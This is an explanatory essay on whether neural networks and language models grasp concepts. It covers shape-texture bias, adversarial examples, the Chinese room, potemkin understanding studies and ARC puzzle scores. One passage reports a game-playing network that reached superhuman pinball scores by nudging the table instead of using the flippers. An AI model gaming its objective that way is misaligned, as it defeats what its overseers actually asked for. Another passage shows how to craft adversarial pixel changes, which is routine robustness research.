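The best-known evidence that networks and people classify images by different features comes from Robert Geirhos and colleagues. In 2018 they made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always classified the pictures by shape, calling this one a cat, while standard convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs mostly classified them by texture.

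This bias came largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues gave photographs the textures of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A network trained on these pictures relied much more on shape.

In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a network that could not use an object's overall shape. It scored small square patches of a photograph separately for every category and added up the scores, with no information about where the patches had been. It still classified photographs about as well as AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 started the boom in deep learning. So a network can score well on a standard test of object recognition without grasping how an object's parts fit together. Ordinary networks may do more than this, since they can use the arrangement of the parts, but their scores on the test can't show that they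 do.

Researchers call it *shortcut learning* when a network relies on something that predicts the right answer in the test pictures but has little to do with the question. Freiesleben mentions networks that tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Such shortcuts can be hard to spot, even with a heat map, which colours a picture to show which pixels mattered most to the output. Duede describes a heat map that highlights an eagle's beak and eyes. In another case the map might highlight the background instead, because wildlife photographs tend to have blurry backgrounds. Even when the map highlights the beak, a researcher who concludes that the network recognises eagles by their beaks could be wrong, because the map does not show what about those pixels mattered.

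These experiments mostly concern older convolutional networks. Vision transformers, a newer design, can relate distant patches of a picture to one another from the first layer. Two comparisons from 2026 cover how such models represent textures. Neither tests shape against texture, so they do not settle whether newer networks still have the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues found.

de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, showed 51 people three textures at a time, for a fifth of a second, and asked which was the odd one out. The textures were either natural or synthetic, with three levels of realism among the synthetic ones. People easily picked out the crudest type, made of black and white squares, but found the other types hard to tell apart. Three vision transformers represented the types in a similar pattern. On a scale where 1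 means that one set of representations fully predicts another, the transformer CLIP scored at least 0.9 between any two of the three more realistic types. A convolutional network, VGG-19, scored only about 0.1 for any pair.

de Paolis and colleagues think the architecture probably explains the difference. This is plausible but far from certain. They tested only one convolutional network, and the match with people rests on six pairs of texture types. The models also had different training objectives. The paper describes their training data as shared, but CLIP and another of the transformers, DINO-v2, originally learned from far larger collections of images than VGG-19 did.

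In a companion study of more convolutional networks, *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) took 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped" and "woven", and grouped them automatically using texture statistics from 12 networks. Identifying a picture's class among 47 equally common ones takes about 5.5 bits of information, and the best grouping recovered about 2.7. Networks that better matched brain and behavioural data on object recognition did no better with textures (the correlation was −0.13), though with only 12 networks the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. A convolutional network may therefore rely on texture to classify objects without grouping textures as people do.

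### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a network fail. In a well-known case, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. After researchers added noise too faint for people to notice, the network labelled the photograph a gibbon, with higher confidence.

An attacker can make such a picture by adapting the training procedure, keeping the weights fixed and shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error. Suppose a unit receives 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.5 or −0.5. The attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01. Each change is too small to notice, but together they raise the unit's total by 784 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 3.92, because they all push it in the same direction.

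Boge reports that a network trained on examples of this kind will probably still fail on examples made by a different method, such as adding simulated snow. Heavier snow does not always make the network perform worse, even though it hides more of the object from a person. Boge compares the network's failure to a police officer letting a wanted man through a checkpoint because the man has put on a little make-up. One would hardly explain this mistake by saying that the officer has an unusual concept of the man.

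Ilyas and colleagues found that the features that make networks vulnerable are often real regularities rather than accidents of the training set. These features help to classify new photographs, even though a tiny change destroys them. Freiesleben accepts this but still thinks networks fail to rank features properly. Even if part of a panda's fur has a gibbon-like pattern, the animal's shape should determine the classification.

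### Functional concept proxies

Boge's explanation is that networks have *functional concept proxies*. A proxy in ordinary life is someone who can vote for a colleague at a meeting but can't do the rest of her job. In the same way, a part of a network is a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it

- has the same effects as a concept would in every task in the set, and
- fails to have them in some task outside it.

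The definition is deliberately easy to satisfy. Boge accepts that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for *person*, though only because its designers built it in. He thinks deep networks are special because they develop their own proxies.

Boge's main example is a network that generates pictures of scenes, which Bau and colleagues studied in 2018. They found units connected with trees, and the more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees appeared in the pictures. Boge compares this with Alzheimer's disease, in which a patient who loses a concept tends to fail across different tasks that require it. So the units function in some ways like a concept of trees.

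But the network also put vertical bars and greyish-violet smudges into its pictures, which Bau and colleagues removed by switching off the units responsible. A person who learns what bedrooms look like would not conclude that smudges belong in them. Boge argues that if the network treats smudges the same way as beds, it is doubtful that anything means anything to it. He thinks it more likely that the network has learned which patterns of pixels occur together.

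The smudges may not show this much. A painter with a shaky hand puts wobbles into every bed she paints, but wobbles are not part of her concept of a bed. The generator's smudges could similarly come from a fault in how it produces pictures. Ruling this out would require evidence that the network treats smudges as belonging in bedrooms, which the faulty pictures alone do not provide.

Boge's other argument concerns *plasticity*, the way a concept grows through new connections with other concepts. He borrows the example of a student who starts a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics". By the end she has connected her concept of epigenetics with diabetes, antibiotics and many other things, but it is still the same concept. Boge doubts that a network could do this, because its connections are fixed and its training serves a single objective. Shea describes a related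 difficulty with basic networks, which store everything they learn in the same weights, so training them on something new can erase what they learned before.

This is a real difference from people, but it is smaller in language models than in the networks Boge had in mind. A user can describe an invented animal to a chatbot and ask what it would eat, and the model can answer from the description without any change to its weights. But unlike the student, who remembers her course, the model retains nothing of the description once it is no longer in the input.

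### Clever Hans and the reverse case

Networks sometimes succeed using features that work only in their training and test data. Researchers call this the *Clever Hans problem*, after a horse who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof, but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. One network reached superhuman scores at a pinball video game by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch, and it hardly used the flippers. A real pinball machine would have shut down the game after a few hard nudges.

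Boge is at least as worried about the opposite case, which he calls the *Actually Smart Hans problem*. Here the network predicts correctly from features that are real and hold up on new data, but nobody has a concept for those features, so scientists cannot say why the predictions are correct.

He builds the case from particle physics, where people have the concepts and can check whether a network depends on them. Chang and colleagues trained a network to pick out simulated collisions that had produced a new particle. They gave it basic measurements, but not the particle's mass, which physicists calculate from them. To test whether the network still depended on the mass, they removed that information from the data by giving each collision a weight. If 200 collisions fall in one range of masses and 50 in another, each collision in the first range gets a weight of 1/200 and each in the second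 gets 1/50, so both ranges have a total weight of 1 and neither stands out. In one of their two simulations, this reduced the network to guessing. In the other, that happened only after they also removed information about the angles at which particles flew off.

Another network, SciNet, learned to predict the motion of a pendulum. Iten and colleagues gave it three internal units to summarise its input. One unit came to track the damping and another the spring constant, which are the two quantities in the physicists' equation. The third stayed almost inactive.

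Iten and colleagues recognised the two quantities because they already knew what to plot the units against. With a less familiar system, they might have found two useful numbers without knowing what those numbers measured. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a rough parallel. In a 2020 competition, it matched laboratory measurements to within experimental accuracy in two thirds of the test cases. A staff member at Foldit, an online protein-folding game, said that AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly improving anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence determines its shape.

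The reverse case makes it harder to draw conclusions from a mismatch with human concepts. Duede asks what reason there could be to believe that networks have concepts no human could interpret, even in principle. Lasting success on new data is some reason to think that a network has found a real regularity, but it does not show that the network can use that regularity for anything else. Boge predicts, but does not show, that the physics network would fail at any task that required connecting mass with particles or collisions. His prediction seems likely to be right.

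### Human concepts are patchy too

Defenders of network concepts reply that people also fail in unexpected cases. Freiesleben himself says that having a concept comes in degrees, and that a child may add positive numbers but not negative ones. Nobody would say she has only a proxy for addition. Taken strictly, Boge's definition might count many human concepts as proxies, because most people's concepts fail in some task.

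The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds that the comparison between people and networks is often unfair. An image classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer that a picture looks like a panda that has something wrong with it. Zhou and Firestone found that people could often predict which wrong label a network would give to an adversarial picture, so some of these mistakes make sense to people. Buckner also says that human players might well exploit the nudging trick in the pinball game. Boge answers that the pictures people can decipher are a selected subset, and that many adversarial examples look just like an ordinary panda.

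The reply works against the argument that a network lacks a concept simply because it sometimes fails, but it is weaker against an argument based on the kind of failure. Someone who mistakes a panda for another animal in fog will usually correct herself when the fog clears, or when a friend points out the black patches around its eyes. In the altered photograph, the panda was clearly visible all along. Better evidence would come from testing whether a network can correct its answer using other things it has learned about pandas.

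### Form without meaning

None of the evidence so far would change Searle's mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the symbols against the rules and passes out other symbols, and the rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, though he understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because a program is defined by rules for handling symbols, and following such rules is not enough to know what the symbols mean.

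One response is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. Another response is to put the computer in a robot with cameras, so that its symbols have causal links to things in the world. He answered that the cameras would only supply more symbols.

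The crucial premise, that handling symbols by rules can never be enough for meaning, rests mainly on the intuition about the room. That intuition may be unreliable, because a rulebook that could sustain any conversation would be too large to imagine. A critic can also point out that a single neuron understands nothing either. Searle replied that brains have causal powers that programs lack, but he never described those powers in enough detail for anyone to test a machine for them. As Boge notes, Searle later argued that even unconscious thoughts are about things only through a connection with consciousness. On that view, whether networks understand concepts depends on whether they are conscious.

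Bender and Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. The model receives only the form, they reason, so it cannot learn the relation. They illustrate this with a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to pose as one of them. When a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer because it has never come across a stick or a bear.

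The argument is weakest where it infers that a model that never receives the other half cannot learn anything about it. Othello-GPT got its internal board from lists of moves alone, so form can carry a good deal of information about the structure of what lies behind it. Bender and Koller could reply that Othello is a special case, because its moves completely determine the board, whereas text about bears leaves out much of what there is to know about bears. That is fair, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that a model trained on text has an incomplete grasp of meaning, and experiments would be needed to find out how incomplete.

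The argument also does not apply to CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, not from linguistic form alone. Searle would object to CLIP just as much, because he would regard the pictures as only more symbols.

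## Whether networks can apply the concepts they define

A student who can explain the sunk cost fallacy can usually also recognise it when a friend sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Exams depend on this connection, because an examiner asks only a few questions about a concept and infers from the answers how the student would handle other cases. The inference works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of fairly predictable ways, which good questions catch. Networks may misunderstand concepts in other ways, so a model could pass the exam and then misapply the concept in cases that a person who passed would get right.

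### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a formal version of this argument. They start with all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as poems that might be haikus. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function f that gives each text a 1 if it counts as a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all the interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* S is then a minimal set of texts for which

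if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who gets every text in the keystone set right must have the correct interpretation, f\*. A language model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets the whole keystone set right but its interpretation differs from f\*. Each text it gets wrong is a *potemkin*, named after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades.

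Suppose that people could misunderstand haikus in just two ways, by thinking that the middle line has eight syllables or that any three-line poem will do:

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about spring | 5-8-5 poem about spring | 5-7-5 poem about winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | yes |
| Person who counts 5-8-5 | no | yes | no |
| Person who accepts any three lines | yes | yes | yes |
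| Model with an odd gap | yes | no | no |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because both mistaken people accept it as a haiku. The model passes by correctly rejecting it, but it also rejects every haiku about winter, an error no examiner would think to test for.

Mancoridis and colleagues point out that keystone sets are valid tests for models if models can have exactly the same interpretations as people. The tests would also be valid under a weaker condition, since models might have fewer misunderstandings than people, or different ones that the same questions happened to catch. Experiments are needed to find out whether actual models meet even the weaker condition.

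### Defining and using 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. They asked the models to define each concept, because a correct definition from a person would suggest that the person understood it. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time.

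The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they decided whether something was an example of the concept. In generation, they produced an example that met set constraints, such as a game in which particular players have a strictly dominant strategy. In editing, they changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

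The *potemkin rate* is based on how often a model went wrong with concepts that it had defined correctly. It averaged 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. These numbers are not directly comparable, because classification offered two choices and guessing would get half the answers right. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore doubled the error rate for that task:

potemkin rate = 2 × (share of wrong answers)

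The classification rate of 0.55 is double the share of wrong answers, which was 27.5%. The other two rates needed no such adjustment, so 0.40 means that 40% of the answers were wrong. The models therefore gave a smaller share of wrong answers when classifying, though guessing would also have helped them more there.

In the study's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme. It then correctly answered, when asked, that the words did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this combination of answers impossible for a person. The combination is odd, but the last answer suggests that the model had the necessary information about rhyme and failed to use it when choosing the word.

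The researchers also tested whether models had wrong but stable interpretations of concepts or conflicting ones. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether that text fitted the concept. The average incoherence score was 0.22, which is also a doubled figure, so models disagreed with their own earlier output about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03.

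Another automated procedure needed no human graders. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. Because a model might approve everything it wrote, it also had to produce slightly wrong answers, which it should then have marked as wrong. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer as wrong.

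This procedure gave an average potemkin rate of 0.62, meaning that 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound, because it doesn't count cases where a model misunderstands something and accepts its own wrong answer. That supports a lower bound of 31% on how often something went wrong, but 0.62 is not a proportion. This reasoning also treats every error, even an arithmetic mistake, as a conceptual misunderstanding. o3-mini scored 0.66 here, despite hardly ever disagreeing with its own examples in the incoherence test. It may have chosen easy, textbook examples when it was free to choose.

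### Objections to the potemkin study

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also fail to apply rules they can state. Many can explain the difference between "who" and "whom" but still get it wrong in an email. The post accepts that this gap may be larger in language models, but the study by Mancoridis and colleagues can't establish how much larger, because it didn't test people on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Some of these examples are persuasive, but they don't replace a human control group.

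Another complaint in the post is that doubling the error rate inflates the figures. The doubled figure compares a model with guessing, which is reasonable, but it is easy to misread, especially in a table next to two rates that are not doubled.

A definition may also be too easy a keystone, since a teacher would not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until she had used it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications. Passing these only modestly raised the chance that a model would get ten more questions right. But ten in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that was right 90% of the time, independently on each question, would meet it only 35% of the time.

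Some of the models' "errors" on psychological biases may also be reasonable disagreements with the labels. Behavioural scientists made these labels by judging posts from a Reddit thread in which people ask whether they are overreacting.

The study gives good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to how well these models would use a concept, but it does not show that they lacked the concepts. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the benchmark does not seem to have been rerun on models from 2026. The closest test to a rerun uses puzzles.

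### Scores on the ARC puzzles

François Chollet published the first set of ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because the rule is unfamiliar, a model cannot solve the puzzle by repeating a definition from its training text.

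A model might solve ARC-AGI puzzles by remembering them, so ARC Prize, which runs the tests, verifies a score only if it has tested the model on hidden puzzles. Most scores on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* are self-reported and come from public puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, Claude Opus 5 has a verified score of 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's July 2026 page on the model. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports 98.5% on the same test, but this score is self-reported.

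The human score depends on who takes the test. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Another study put the average human score at 64% on a somewhat easier public set. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle in the harder ARC-AGI-2, and at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve these puzzles without training, but not that a typical person can solve all of them.

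ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. When it came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By July, ARC Prize had verified a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September, it published two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

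The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize uses the Standard score, 62.7%, for comparisons with other models. The higher Provider Adapter score is arguably no less fair for comparisons with people, since a person also remembers what she worked out a few minutes earlier.

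A harness can also contain much of the solution. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The strategy seems to have come mostly from the builders. ARC Prize says the Provider Adapter manages memory and does not supply strategies for particular games, so GPT-6 Astra's result is much better evidence about the model itself.

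### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct grid does not show which rule produced it. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced simpler puzzles grouped around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". People did far better on them than any machine at that time.

Two years later, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these problems to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They also asked the models to state each rule in words, and compared the answers with the rules the designers intended. Given the grids as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour, o3 got up to 77% of the outputs right, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures.

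In one problem, the output should be the colour in the middle of the input. The colours were coded as numbers, and Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the correct output only because of a coincidence in the numbering. About 27% of o3's correct outputs came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people.

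The human figure for unintended rules is uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct outputs. If all of those were unintended, the figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the real gap could be smaller than the reported one. People also saw no code numbers that could mislead them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that others had used scores on the numerical version as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

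A model may not have used the rule it stated, but in more than 90% of the cases checked, its output grid followed from that rule. The stated rules are therefore reasonable evidence of the ones the model used, particularly where they led to a wrong answer.

With pictures, the models instead stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Even with programming tools, o3 got only 29% of the grids right, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of the problems. Gemini got about 6% right and stated the intended rule for 24%. A common error was misjudging the size of the grid. Accuracy alone can therefore underestimate a model's grasp of the rule as well as overestimate it.

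Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer models on 1,600 new puzzles about the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle had three examples and ten test grids, to check how consistently a model applied a rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, so in 70% of the puzzles it had something that worked for some grids and not others. If it had either found the rule and applied it every time or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles and none in the rest.

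The scores alone don't show whether the networks have a partial rule or apply a correct rule unreliably. Some other evidence favours a partial rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles, and with three examples of each it solved all ten grids in only 2% of cases. With 24 examples, this rose to 58%. The extra examples presumably eliminated rules that had fitted the first three by accident. No human participants tried the new puzzles, so it is unclear how consistently people would solve them.

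The best model was weakest on counting (33%), "same and different" (36%) and putting things in order (40%), and strongest on finding the centre (83%). Its activations tended to group puzzles by the operation required, such as moving or recolouring objects, more than by the intended concept. In the layer where this tendency was strongest, a puzzle's activations were closer to those of a puzzle with the same operation than to those of one with a different operation 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. After allowing for visual similarity, the figure was still about 72%. This suggests that the model represents operations in a fairly general way, but Mondorf and colleagues did not alter these activations to test whether its answers would change.

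### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, adapted the potemkin study to the ARC puzzles. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on five uses of each puzzle's rule. A model had to

- write a program that carries out the rule,
- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow it,
- make a new pair that follows it,
- repair a pair that breaks it,
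- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

On 400 public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the three models named above solved 84–89% in the ordinary way. Across all five models, the share of puzzles on which a model passed all the new tasks ranged from 21% to 58%. Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every task, since a model that passed each one 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 33% of the time. The models did better than their pass rates on individual tasks would predict if the tasks were independent. This could mean that a model which grasps a rule can use it in several ways, or just that some puzzles are easy on every task.

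Gemini and Claude had similar scores on the ordinary test, but Gemini passed all five tasks on 58% of the puzzles and Claude on 38%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score, 63%, yet did about as well as Claude on the five tasks. A ranking by ordinary scores would therefore mislead anyone who needed a model to use a rule flexibly.

Writing the program and judging new pairs were the hardest tasks, whereas definitions were the easy part of the potemkin study. This is probably because textbooks already define a haiku, but a model has to work out a puzzle's rule for itself.

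Beger and colleagues also looked at puzzles for which a model had written a correct program but failed another task. The failed answer agreed with the model's own program in only 21% of cases, which they take as direct evidence of something like potemkin understanding. This low agreement is not very surprising, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. But it does show that the model was not faithfully applying a slightly different rule of its own. It would be more useful to know how often a model failed another task after writing a correct program.

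Another of their experiments suggests that unreliability explains many of the failures. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed all five tasks. When it attempted each of the five tasks once more, it failed at least once 25.5% of the time. When it attempted a single task five more times, it failed at least once 20.2% of the time. Testing different uses of the rule exposed somewhat more failures, but repeating one use was enough to expose most of them.

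On 50 new, unpublished puzzles, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time. Again there is no human score for comparison. Members of the team checked only that someone other than the puzzle's author could solve it in the ordinary way. The models mostly ran with low reasoning effort and are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

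Scientific concepts have to work for new problems as well as familiar ones. Kepler's ellipses could predict where the planets would be, but Newton's law of gravitation also applied to problems the ellipses could not address. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has made the advance from Kepler to Newton.

They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions were nearly perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it a little further on examples of a different quantity, the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

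F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that had been using this law internally should learn to output the force from a few examples, but this one predicted it poorly. When Vafa and colleagues used software to find the formula that best described the network's predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which makes no physical sense, and three of the five did not include distance.

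The test may have been somewhat unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the network could probably learn very little from the positions about that mass, which the formula includes. That would make the exact law hard to recover, but it doesn't explain why distance was missing.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones, and it never fully learned how they were arranged. Without a good map of space, it could hardly compute distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so the network would learn to recover from small errors.

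The new network still did not arrive at Newton's law. When it could use the previous 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, as if it had followed Kepler. When it could use only two positions, this was reversed. The reason is that the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the pull of gravity. With only two positions, the network has too little information to fit an ellipse directly, so computing the pull works better.

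So a network of this kind could represent the force, but only after people who already knew Newton's law had chosen the right restriction. The restricted network also made worse long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would not have favoured it. Liu and colleagues gave every orbit the same central mass, so their network could not have learned how force depends on mass. They also did not repeat the test of whether the network could transfer what it had learned to a new task. Their result explains part of the original failure well, but does not show that the network had Newton's concept of force.

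Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello. They gave networks trained on the game new tasks that depended only on the board, and checked whether the networks treated identical boards alike and different boards differently. The trained transformer did no better than an untrained copy. Networks also tended to treat different boards as the same when the boards allowed the same legal moves. Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board for the task it was trained on, but the newer results suggest that such a representation may not be readily available for other tasks, which counts against calling it a concept.

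### Which errors would show that a concept is missing

A score of 95% on a fair sample of exam questions is good evidence that a model will get about 95% of similar questions right. It is evidence that the model understands a concept only if whatever produced those answers would also work on other tasks that use the concept. Long experience justifies assuming this about people, but researchers have to test it in networks, partly by examining how a network's errors relate to one another.

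A person or model whose errors are consistent with one another may still have the concept. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables has a false belief about haikus, just as someone can be wrong about where arthritis occurs and still have the concept of arthritis. Occasional slips are also compatible with having a concept, especially if they become rarer when the person or model has more time.

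Failing Freeborn's test of stability is more damaging. A model fails it when its answer changes with something that should not matter. In ConceptARC, the numbers that stand for colours are arbitrary, so the same puzzle can be presented with the numbers swapped. A model that was using the idea of "the middle one" should give the same answer in the new colours, while a model that was sorting the numbers often would not. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 suggest that models do depend too much on the usual numbering.

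Contradictions between a model's uses of a concept suggest that it doesn't understand the concept, but researchers should check whether it can resolve them. They could show the model its own correct definition beside its mistaken example and ask it to find the problem. If it corrects the example and avoids the same mistake in new cases, it probably had the concept and failed to apply it. If it corrects only that example, or changes the definition to fit the mistake, it had probably done little more than memorise the definition.

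## Whether understanding needs a self-model, and whether networks have one

A student who notices that her example of a haiku contradicts her own definition can think "I got that wrong". Her thought is about herself as well as about haikus. Suppose that nobody understands anything without the ability to have such thoughts. There is then a quick argument against networks:

- To understand something, one must be able to tell how one takes it to be from how it actually is.
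- That ability requires representing one's own states as one's own and as possibly mistaken.
- Networks do not represent their own states in this way.
- Networks therefore do not understand anything.

A *self-model* is a system's representation of its own states, abilities or situation as its own. The argument has no premise about consciousness, so one can assess it without deciding whether networks are conscious.

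### Kant, Davidson, Hofstadter and Metzinger

Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that the "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations, since otherwise they would be nothing to that person. For example, to know that it is four o'clock, someone who hears a clock strike four times has to connect the four sounds as ones she herself has heard. She need not think about herself each time, because Kant required only that she be able to add "I think".

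Donald Davidson's essay *Rational Animals* (1982) connects self-representation with error more directly than Kant, who was concerned with what holds thoughts together. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket is surprised when he finds the pocket empty. Davidson thought that to be surprised, the man must notice a contrast between what he believed and what is so. He concluded that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs, and that animals without language have none.

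In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), Douglas Hofstadter explains the self as a kind of loop. A brain builds up symbols for the things around it until it has one for itself, and this symbol then influences the brain activity it represents. On his view selves come in degrees, so a dog has more of one than a mosquito. Thomas Metzinger argues in *Being No One* (2003) that there are no selves, only self-models that their owners do not recognise as models. Both writers are explaining what a self is, and Metzinger is mostly explaining conscious experience. Neither shows that a creature without a self-model couldn't understand haikus. The argument that understanding needs a self-model has to rest on reasoning like Kant's or Davidson's.

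### Dogs, infants, shoppers and phones

A dog runs behind the sofa for its ball, doesn't find it, and looks in the garden. It has changed its view of where the ball is, apparently without thinking about its own beliefs.

The example of the dog shows an ambiguity in the argument. Distinguishing how one takes things to be from how they are could mean two things, and the argument is most convincing to someone who confuses them. The first is only that one's view changes when the world turns out to be different. The dog can do that, and it doesn't seem to need a self-model. The second is being able to think "I was wrong". That requires a self-model, but it is much less obvious that understanding requires this ability.

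Infants raise the same difficulty. Babies a few months old look longer at apparently impossible events, such as one solid object passing through another, which suggests some grasp of how objects behave. Most children do not recognise themselves in a mirror until about 18 months, and they usually pass standard false-belief tests at about four. Davidson could answer that babies react without understanding, but this answer comes close to making his premise true by definition.

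Some self-monitoring starts early in childhood. Louise Goupil and colleagues reported in 2016 that 20-month-olds who had to point to a hidden toy turned to a parent for help more often when it was harder to know where the toy was.

Robert Hampton did a comparable experiment with rhesus monkeys in 2001. He showed them a picture and later let them choose between taking a memory test for a good reward and skipping it for a smaller one. The monkeys did better on tests they chose than on tests they had to take, as if they knew when they had forgotten. But a faint memory might make a monkey skip the test even if the monkey doesn't represent the memory as faint. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended explanations of this kind. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), researchers made progress on this dispute only when they combined behavioural evidence with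 evidence from the brain.

People can understand a great deal despite having poor self-knowledge. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A defender of the argument can accept this, because the shoppers could still represent their preferences as their own while being wrong about the causes. By the same standard, a network's reports about itself need not be mostly right.

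At the other extreme, a phone displays how much charge it has left and warns its owner when the battery is wearing out. Its estimate can be wrong, and the phone may correct it after a full charge. This is a kind of self-model, but nobody thinks that the phone understands electricity. The argument is only that understanding requires a self-model, so the phone is not a counterexample. But if a readout of some internal quantity counted as the required self-model, the argument would be too easy to answer, so the self-model has to include how the system takes the world to be.

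A weaker version of the argument might hold despite these cases. Perhaps only reflective understanding, such as a doctor's ability to question her own diagnosis, requires a self-model. Networks could then have simpler understanding even if they lack a self-model.

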